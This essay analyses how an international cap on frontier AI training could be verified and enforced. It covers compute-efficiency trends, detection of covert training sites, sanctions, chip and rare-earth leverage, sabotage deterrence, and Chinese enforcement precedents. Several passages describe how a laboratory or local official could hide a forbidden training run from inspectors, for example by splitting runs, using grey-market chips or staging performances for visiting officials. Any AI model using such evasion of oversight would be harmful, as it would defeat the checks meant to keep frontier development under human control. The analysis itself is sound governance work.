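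Improvements like these are frequent. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then compared capability with training compute. They estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a level that once took 10^26 operations to reach would take one thirty-sixth as many after two years, or about 2.8 × 10^24.

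| Same capability | Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 days | 140 MW |
| Now | 10^26 | 10,000 | 290 days | 14 MW |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10,000 | 8 days | 14 MW |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 80 days | 1.4 MW |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on how much extra compute improves a model when the method stays the same, and Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure this for only three model families, all from Meta. Their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the compute needed after two years could be from 10^26 down to 4 × 10^22. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, which would cut the power needed by a further 60% over two years if the covert programme could get the newest chips.

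A treaty that limited research might slow this decline. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If declared laboratories ran fewer experiments, they would make fewer discoveries for a covert programme to copy, and the programme would have too few chips to make up the difference itself. If efficiency doubled each year, the task that first needed 10^26 operations would still need 2.5 × 10^25 after two years, nine times as many as at the sixfold rate.

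*AI 2040* shows how a treaty could help a covert programme. Its plan makes all AI research public so that no company or country can gain a hidden lead, but a covert programme could then read every advance as soon as it appeared. The LessWrong user 2001zhaozhao concluded from Kaplan's figures that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so the pause could not last as long. Keeping research secret would stop covert programmes from reading it, but would also make it harder for governments to know what those programmes might be able to do.

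Governments could also measure capability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan responds that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, and notes that it leaves out the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. A loss limit would become outdated more slowly than a compute cap, but nobody can measure loss without access to the model, so it can't help find undeclared models.

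### How likely detection is

Published estimates are judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project thinks that other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology. It is more confident that no such project would still be hidden by 2040 in its scenario, which assumes better tools such as lie detectors and AI verification that protects secrets. In the online debate about *AI 2040*, one participant put the chance that spies would find a covert project at over 70%, assuming that the great powers had already dismantled their most advanced chip factories. If the spies found the project in time, that chance would be just above the 67% needed to deter cheating with mild penalties in the earlier example, and well above the 25% needed with heavy ones.

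These estimates are plausible for large projects, but they are probably too high for a site with 10,000 chips, unless chip records are much better than the smuggling figures suggest. Combining methods improves the chance of detection. If chip records had a 50% chance of exposing the site, intelligence 40%, and satellites and informers 20% each, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 81%. But this assumes that the methods fail independently, and a state that is good at keeping secrets would probably be better at evading all of them.

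Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three, and that neither number came from seismologists. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check from a distance. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by limiting only training runs that need a very large site, but as methods improved, more and more dangerous work would fit below the limit.

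## What can be done to a state that breaks the rules

Detection deters a state only if it expects others to respond. If a government thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being punished once caught, a penalty of 300 counts as only 100, which raises the detection probability needed in the earlier example from 25% to 50%. Police and courts make penalties fairly predictable within a country. No similar authority stands above states, so other states have to impose any penalty themselves, and they will consider what they would lose by doing so.

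The UN Security Council comes closest to such an authority. It can order all UN members to apply sanctions and can authorise military force if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. China and the United States, which could most easily break a limit on frontier AI, could therefore veto any action against themselves, and Russia could veto action against a friendly state. The veto also weakens international courts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and backing rebels there. When Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution.

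States can still respond without the Council, alone or in groups.

| Response | Who can use it, and against whom | Speed | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence, against anyone | Days | May expose spies or methods |
| Suspended benefits | Treaty members, against a member that gains from the treaty | Weeks | Less cooperation, perhaps fewer inspections |
| Trade measures | Large economies, against states that need their goods or customers | Months to years | Lost trade and retaliation |
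| Chip export controls | The United States and a few allies, against states that import chips | A year or more | Lost sales; the target builds its own industry |
| Matching the violation | States with frontier AI, against each other | Weeks to months | The danger that the treaty was meant to prevent |
| Sabotage | States with strong cyber or intelligence services, against most others | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation and lost access |
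| Military action | Strong militaries, against weaker ones | Hours to days | War |

Publicising a violation and suspending benefits are the easiest responses to agree on, but they are probably too weak to protect a strict training cap. Suspension works only if the treaty gives members something they would miss. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives members access to AI chips. They could normally buy chips from one another under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members even ordinary processors made with manufacturing methods from about 2011 or later.

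### Two precedents for exclusion

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also penalised countries for staying out. Members had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Each country that joined left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, so staying out became more expensive. Scholars often cite South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics, as a country that joined because of the trade limits. Every UN member has now joined.

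The trade limits had a lot of help, though. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and rich countries set up a fund to pay for the switch in developing ones, which China and India joined the treaty to use. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories. A permanent member of the Security Council thus accepted a penalty, but a mild one, for chemicals it had little reason to keep. (The treaty did not prevent illegal production of one of them, CFC-11, in China in the 2010s.)

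North Korea wanted nuclear weapons far more than Russia wanted CFCs. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Council ordered sanctions five days later. China and Russia voted for those sanctions and for much heavier ones in 2016 and 2017. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80% in 2018, but it kept its weapons. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones.

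North Korea is small and poor and has almost no allies, yet it kept its nuclear weapons. A covert training run might finish in a month, so sanctions imposed years later could punish the state but not prevent the run. The draft superintelligence treaty is meant to make leaving harder. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines during that time. This would work well if the government were leaving in good faith, but a government that planned to build superintelligence would have no reason to cooperate.

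For most countries, frontier AI is probably closer to CFCs than to nuclear weapons, because they want the commercial benefits and can't make advanced chips themselves. In 2023 and 2024 G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, phased out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to keep its access to American technology, and this required no action by the Security Council.

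### Throttling China

China is a much harder target. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI development ("throttling") to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

The obvious thing to throttle is computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates what strict American controls on smuggling, rented computing and chip sales would achieve. In 2027 they would raise the American lead in computing from six times China's to twelve times. By 2030 the effect would depend mainly on how many chips China could make for itself:

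| American computing in 2030, as a multiple of China's | Looser controls | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip industry grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| China's chip industry grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

If American computing were the same under both policies, strict controls would reduce China's computing by about 70% in the first case and 40% in the second. So the threat of strict controls is substantial but will probably weaken. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China's drive for its own AI supply chain began long before the American chip restrictions, so lifting the restrictions would not necessarily end it.

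The delay would also be shorter than these percentages suggest. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a country that lost half its compute would need less than five months of progress to make up for the loss. This rough calculation leaves out that China could also run fewer experiments, which would slow its search for better methods.

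Export controls work too slowly to punish one illegal training run, because the chips a country already owns keep working. They are better suited to getting a deal in the first place, as Goldstein and Salib propose. But Rhodium Group describes an argument, popular with American supporters of strict controls, that the United States can safely pace its own development only if China is slowed down in parallel. If controls stayed in place on those grounds whatever China did, they would give Beijing no reason to sign.

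Washington has also already imposed some of the restrictions it could have threatened, through its November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Offering to lift these restrictions in return for a deal might now be more useful than threatening new ones.

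But China would have to believe the offer. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). That December it approved sales of the more capable H200 chip. If the US loosens controls for revenue and tightens them after a spy scandal, China can't easily conclude that they depend on how it behaves over AI.

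### Rare earths

China can respond to pressure much faster than chip controls take effect. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are essential to the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In 2024 it made 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

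In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and magnets made from them, partly in response to Trump's tariffs. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production. In October China announced wider rules, which would have covered some magnets made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, according to S&P Global. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended a recent rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

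Washington gave up a technology control, at least temporarily, within weeks of a Chinese threat. North Korea and the United Arab Emirates had no comparable way to hurt a country that penalized them. Rhodium Group expects that the United States won't fully commit to strict chip controls, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

The truce is also fragile. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China has extended its suspension of the October rules only to 10 January 2027 and that the April licences still apply. Shipments remain far below their earlier level, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A former Chinese diplomat says in the same article that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. After the November chip rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures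 if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The International Energy Agency estimates that the full October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, according to Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms*. Actual losses would probably be much smaller, because that figure is the total value of the production exposed. Cutting supplies also has a downside for China. In April 2025 it cut them to almost every country, including many that had no part in its dispute with Washington, which gave them all a reason to build their own mines and magnet factories.

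In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, Teer (2026) proposes that the United States, its European allies and other G7 countries jointly threaten to restrict China's access to their markets and semiconductor technology. This would be a more serious threat than any the United States could make alone. But the allies would have to stay united while their own car factories ran short of magnets, and to enforce an AI treaty, they would have to do so in response to a violation their voters couldn't see.

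China and the United States could in principle use these measures to hold each other to a treaty, since each can badly hurt the other's industry without anyone's permission. But both already use them in disputes over tariffs, farm goods and chips. A government that has withheld magnets over tariffs has less left to withhold over AI, and the other side may not be able to tell which dispute a restriction is about.

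### Could anyone penalise the United States?

Most American allies probably couldn't do much if the United States broke the rules. In a trade-war exercise described in *Game Over* (2025), teams playing Europe, the rest of North America and other countries judged that the United States had escalation dominance, meaning it could keep raising the pressure beyond what they could bear. They put reaching a deal with Washington ahead of finding other customers. The players weren't governments, but their reasoning was sound, because the economies they represented depended more on exports than the American economy did, and many of those exports went to the United States.

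A few US allies control things that American AI companies need. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips. Both rely on American military protection, and Taiwan could hardly risk losing it over a cap on AI training. Their reluctance to use this leverage might not last. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warns that coercing allies could eventually undermine American influence.

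That leaves China, which could restrict rare earths or match the violation by resuming its own training. International law generally lets a state suspend a treaty with a partner that has seriously broken it. The threat to resume is credible because a government that stopped only when its rival did would want to resume anyway. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 a round while both comply. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first round and, once the other side matches it, 1 in every later round. Over two rounds, cheating and complying both give 6. Over ten, complying gives 30 and cheating 14. Matching can therefore deter cheating if the relationship lasts, but not if one round of cheating is enough to win the race.

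For the same reason, matching would work better for the United States than for China. An American company that resumed training would start with a lead, and China might never catch up. Matching can also destroy the treaty it is meant to protect. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either, and neither country got the other to comply again.

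### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rival states could restrain one another even without a treaty. In their view, a superpower won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, because its survival would be in danger whether its rival controlled a superintelligence or lost control of one. It would therefore disable a threatening project before that project succeeded, and each side, expecting this, would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

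Attackers would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points to earlier sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. It says a stable standoff would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

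Those precedents are only moderately encouraging. The American and Israeli computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. North Korea kept testing nuclear bombs. Neither country could retaliate as China or the United States could.

Covert sabotage might also delay AI development for less time than it delayed centrifuges. An attack that ruins a training run may erase only the work done since the developers last saved a good copy of the model. Corruption of the model that nobody noticed for weeks would do more damage. To cause a long delay, a state would probably have to destroy the chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $4 billion to replace, at the $40,000 per chip used earlier, and the replacements might take many months to arrive. But bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear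 power, and more likely than covert sabotage to start a war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, partly because it would slow both sides down, but warns that sabotage risks military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Companies have good commercial reasons to improve their defences, so this could happen even if no government wanted it.

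Like a treaty, MAIM depends on detection, but it has no inspectors. A state can't sabotage a site it hasn't found, and without an agreed limit, neither government knows how much progress the other will tolerate. MAIM may still be useful as a fallback because it requires no signature or Security Council vote. It is more likely to stop an obvious national superintelligence project than to enforce a training cap.

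### A treaty that permits attacks

The draft superintelligence treaty sets out in advance what would justify an attack. A member that suspected another would notify it and get an explanation within five days. If the explanation didn't satisfy the accuser, a 15-seat council could order an inspection by majority vote, and the suspect would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. If the council voted at once, inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint, long before a 29-day run ended. However, the suspect would have to approve the inspectors, so it could stall unless both sides had agreed on a list beforehand.

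If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI equipment. These actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what would make it stop. But a member with "credible evidence" could attack without the council's permission, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against measured actions.

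Letting each member enforce the treaty itself removes the veto, but it also makes mistakes like the American one about Iraq's weapons more likely to end in an attack. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and the Charter takes priority over other treaties. The draft permits attacks on countries that never signed it, but its members can't waive those countries' rights under the Charter.

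Acting quickly does not guarantee a lasting result either. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in a single raid in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger secret weapons programme. Few countries could carry out even that kind of raid against a distant data centre, so small states would be the most likely targets of the clause. Striking China or the United States would risk nuclear war over a training run, and both governments could reasonably doubt that anyone would order such a strike.

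## Whether Beijing can make its own provinces and companies comply

Foreign penalties make sense only if the government they hit could have prevented the violation. In China this is less certain than the state's reputation for control suggests. A Chinese company could break an AI limit that Beijing sincerely wanted to keep, with help from a mayor who wanted the company to grow. (Whether Beijing would break a limit deliberately is a separate question.)

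### How a decision in Beijing reaches a company

The Communist Party's leaders set priorities, and ministries and commissions turn them into rules. For AI, the most important of these bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet and is both a Party office and a government agency. Below the ministries, the mainland's 31 provincial governments, more than 300 cities, and thousands of counties and districts do most of the daily work of applying rules. At each level a Party secretary outranks the governor or mayor, and officials one level up decide who gets promoted.

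Those promotions have depended heavily on economic growth. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, explain that local governments carry out the environmental policy made by the central government, but superiors give GDP growth more weight than other results when they evaluate local officials. City governments also traditionally paid the staff of their own environmental bureaus, so a bureau that closed a large factory was acting against its employer's interests. In 2016 the environment ministry complained that local governments "act as both player and referee" in monitoring emissions, Reuters reported.

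Local officials have similar reasons to protect AI companies. The central government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and several cities give companies vouchers to rent computing power. A successful laboratory brings local officials tax revenue and prestige, but they are not promoted for noticing that it has trained too large a model.

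When routine enforcement fails, Beijing often runs a campaign, in which it declares a problem urgent, sends teams from the centre, sets deadlines and punishes some officials as a warning to the rest. Feng and colleagues describe how campaigns show local governments what the leadership really cares about, concentrate resources on one problem, and get Beijing information that local officials would otherwise filter. But the leadership can treat only a few problems as urgent at a time.

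### A treaty plan tested on Chinese politics

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on a very different kind of state. Its first phase would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, and require licences for models above a certain size. Each country would have a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which could stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

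In 2025 a participant in a policy sprint run by Apart Research, an AI safety group, examined how this plan could fail in China. The analyst's most basic objection is that Chinese regulators can't be independent of the Party, so officials and favoured companies could push them into small concessions that add up, such as under-reporting a training run. One of the analyst's examples is Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma. In November 2020, shortly after Ma criticised regulators in public, they halted the company's share sale, which was to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

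The Ant case shows that Chinese regulators follow political priorities, but also that Beijing can quickly stop one of the country's most powerful companies. Regulators who obey the leadership are a problem for an AI treaty if the leadership wants to cheat, but an advantage if it wants to comply.

The analyst's objection about local government is harder to answer. A laboratory could become a "regional champion", and local officials could then help it with its safety assessments and delay inspections. Likely candidates include the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui province and the cloud-computing centres in Guizhou, a poor province that has staked much of its development on data centres.

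Companies could also evade the rules without official help. The analyst cites Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose app exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and whose internal oversight was too weak to prevent it. The analyst also imagines a laboratory training several models below the legal threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and then merging them into a much more capable one. This is the least convincing part of the analysis, because merging separately trained models usually achieves much less than one large run. A company could more easily split a long run into several declared jobs, each starting from the weights the last one produced, so inspectors would have to add those jobs together.

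The analyst suggests China's civil nuclear industry as a better model. Its regulators work inside Party-led ministries, but they are technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects some sites. A treaty could similarly require competence, openness and outside checks from China instead of independent regulators. It could also provide local governments with equipment and training, which would let international staff see what happens there without accusing anyone.

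This is sensible advice, but the nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the agency inspects only sites that China has chosen to offer. A few state-owned companies run all the country's reactors, and they have little reason to hide one. The regulators mostly work to prevent accidents, which the operators also want to avoid. An AI regulator, by contrast, would have to stop private companies from doing something profitable.

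### The ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China tried to ban bitcoin mining, a form of large-scale computing that, like AI development, needs chips, cooling and cheap electricity. Miners run specialised computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and a correct guess earns new coins. Beijing announced a crackdown in May, citing financial risk, and provinces began closing mines within weeks.

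China's share of world Bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge University figures reported by Caixin Global (2021). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put it at effectively zero in July and August 2021, 22.29% in September 2021 and 21.11% in January 2022.

Neither the zero nor the sudden return is believable. The Centre gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power, and the pools infer each miner's location from their internet connection. A miner using a virtual private network (VPN) appears to be wherever the VPN's server is. Germany seems to have 3.06% of world mining and Ireland 1.97%, although the Centre knows of no significant mining in either. Chinese miners also could not have found or built hidden sites for more than a fifth of the world's mining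 in a month. The Centre thinks many of them never stopped. They probably hid behind foreign servers in the summer, then felt safe enough to use Chinese ones, which are faster and so slightly more profitable.

Part of the shutdown was real, though. Anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, without knowing where the miners are. On 27 June 2021, that power was less than a third of its level that December, after it had recovered. Many miners had moved their machines abroad, especially to the United States and Kazakhstan.

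China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining has never fully worked. China's share of world mining was back up to 14% by October 2025, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025). Xinjiang, in the far west, had more electricity than it could send elsewhere, and some local governments short of money had built more data centres than they could fill. Making and selling mining machines also stayed legal. Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

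In another crackdown in December 2025, about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang went offline, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). China's mining fell by 14% in a quarter but was still 14% higher than a year before. By the third quarter of 2026, Philpot estimated China's share at 12.2%, or about 115 billion billion guesses a second. If the machines use about 20 joules per trillion guesses, an efficiency between that of the newest models and that of models that had become unprofitable, they draw 2.3 gigawatts. This is as much power as 1.6 million H100s use, or more than 160 of the 14-megawatt sites that could hide a slow frontier training run.

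Cryptocurrency miners can spread their machines over many small sites because each machine works independently. Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so a big training cluster is easier to find than the same number of mining machines. But its operators could explain it more easily, because AI chips can do permitted work, while officials who find thousands of mining machines know what they are for.

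A case in the southern province of Jiangxi shows that a local official can help a company deceive inspectors. In 2017 Xiao Yi, the Party chief of the city of Fuzhou, led a delegation to Germany that helped bring the city a $1.69 billion "supercomputer computing service center", which was in fact a large cryptocurrency mining centre (TechNode, 2021). *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports that the project was presented as a big-data and cloud-computing business and used a tenth of the city's electricity, and that Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect it.

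In 2023, a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking more than 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes, and to six years for abuse of power, which included helping the miners (Cao 2023, *Former adviser jailed for bribery*). The Party's anti-corruption body pursued the case, so Beijing does punish officials who do this. But Xiao had been helping the miners for four years, which is long enough for many training runs.

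### Banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. But from about 2013 global emissions rose unexpectedly. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40–60% of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, using frequent air samples from South Korea and Japan and models of how winds carry the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Rigby and colleagues concluded that factories were probably producing the gas again, because leaks from old foam could not easily explain the increase.

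The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the campaign group's investigators had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry. The Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories. By 2019, annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 level, to around 5,000 tonnes, slightly below their level before 2013.

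This is the most encouraging of the three cases. Beijing stopped an illegal trade among many small manufacturers in two of the provinces where enforcement was weakest, and the ozone layer's recovery does not seem to have been seriously delayed. Foreign exposure probably helped, but may not have been the only cause. Scientists first reported the global rise in May 2018, but measurements of related chemicals suggest that production was already falling in 2017–2018, and central environmental inspectors had visited Shandong in August and September 2017.

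In enforcing a limit on AI, Beijing would lack two of the advantages it had with the foam makers. They could switch to legal chemicals at modest cost, so no province lost a major industry. And the gas drifted over the sea to foreign stations, where scientists could measure it without China's permission. Even so, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first public report of it. A data centre releases nothing comparable, so Beijing would have to find a company's forbidden training run by other means, some of which depend on the same local officials who might be protecting the company.

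### False readings in the war on air pollution

China's 2013–2017 air pollution plan set targets for cleaner air, which local officials could meet by cutting pollution or by reporting less of it. Evidence on the order of events seems to contradict the red-team analyst's claim that falsification declined only when central inspection teams arrived and bypassed local governments.

The largest known improvement in the data came from automation, before those teams existed. Local bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to Beijing, so they could leave out very dirty days. In stages from 2012 to 2014, the ministry connected monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time and raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations did not match. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings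 just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre to an average of about 100, which means the earlier reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air itself had not changed, and the stations kept the same PM10 equipment. Greenstone and colleagues looked at 74 cities one by one and found clear signs of under-reporting in 33. The under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

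Officials then found ways to tamper with the automatic monitors. Caixin Global (2017) reported that in 2016 officials in a district of Xi'an secretly copied the key to a monitoring station that the ministry controlled directly, and used a computer password to alter its data. Others stuffed cotton into the equipment to filter the air.

In January 2017 the environment ministry summoned the government of Linfen, a heavily polluted city in Shanxi province, over its dirty air. Two months later the head of the city's environmental bureau asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the readings. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018) reports that people working for the scheme, who were promised 3,000 yuan a month, tampered with six automatic air-monitoring stations more than 100 times from April 2017 to March 2018, wearing masks and helmets to hide their identities.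 Courts punished 16 people.

Central inspectors were in Shanxi in April and May 2017, so the tampering began at about the time they arrived and continued for ten months after they left. Pressure from Beijing seems to have caused the fraud in this city, because its officials needed better numbers quickly and could not get them honestly. The same could happen under an AI treaty if Beijing punished mayors for every violation on their territory, since mayors would then have good reason to hide any they discovered.

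The inspections were still formidable. Serving or recently retired officials of ministerial rank led the teams, which usually stayed for a month, met residents, took complaints and made spot checks. The first round covered all 31 provinces between January 2016 and September 2017. Feng and colleagues report that, as a result, the authorities imposed 1.43 billion yuan in fines, detained 1,527 people and held 18,199 officials accountable.

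The inspections' effect on air quality is less clear. Feng and colleagues estimate that they lowered the air quality index, on which higher numbers mean dirtier air, by about 2.7 points from an average of 79.5. That drop is only about 3% and barely distinguishable from chance, and the estimate depends on fitting a very flexible curve, which can produce false jumps. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* also finds the effect rather limited.

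Data from coal power plants show a larger effect that faded. During the month of inspection, sulphur dioxide at plants in the inspected cities was 25–52% lower than at plants in cities that inspectors had not yet reached. More than half of that improvement disappeared after the inspectors left. Pollution rebounded faster at plants under the central government than at those under local governments, so direct control from Beijing does not guarantee lasting compliance either.

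A campaign of this kind would work poorly for AI on its own. A one-month visit lasts about as long as a single large training run. After inspectors visited Hebei, the first province inspected, more than three years passed before the second round of environmental inspections began in May 2019. A laboratory there could have finished dozens of such runs in that time.

### How China regulates AI now

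China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, but most of them concern what AI shows to the public. Since 2022, companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the CAC. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to assess the chatbot's safety and register it. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025.

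A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The risks include subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy, so the tests mostly check what a model says and reveal little about whether it could escape human control. Since September 2025, companies have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the files.

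These rules don't limit training. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very capable model for its own research without registering it. The main official text on the dangers of frontier AI, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, appeared in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

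Enforcement is uneven and often comes in campaigns. In April 2025 the CAC started a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and it took action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage. That number suggests that routine enforcement had missed a lot. Control of political content is much tighter. Chinese chatbots generally refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, because anyone can test them by typing a question and the CAC can have an app removed within hours. A forbidden training run is harder to police because the public can't see it, and the model may already exist by the time officials find out.

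### Which limits Beijing could impose, and which would last

| Limit on AI | Imposing it | Sustaining it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a new model from the Chinese public | Days | Likely | Chatbot registration |
| Stopping very large runs at leading laboratories | Days or weeks | Likely with continuous monitoring | Ant Group's share sale |
| Capping runs at data centres in every province | Months | Doubtful | Bitcoin mining |
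| Restricting research methods | Months | Unlikely | None close |
| Stopping the use of weights already published | Not feasible | Not feasible | None close |

Beijing is probably better placed than almost any other government to stop frontier training suddenly. Only a handful of Chinese companies can train frontier models, and most of them are in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai or Shenzhen. Their founders saw regulators halt Ant Group's share listing in 2020 after Jack Ma criticized them. The leadership would not need to pass a new law or win a court case. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told the largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips without publishing a rule.

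Sustaining a cap would be harder. As dangerous training runs needed fewer chips, the government would have to watch many more data centres, including half-empty ones that local governments had built and wanted to fill. Cryptocurrency mining returned to sites like these. An energy policy can succeed if it closes half the mines, but an AI cap would fail if it missed that many data centres. The central government wants AI growth too, so a halt would lose support in Beijing if Chinese companies fell behind or the economy slowed.

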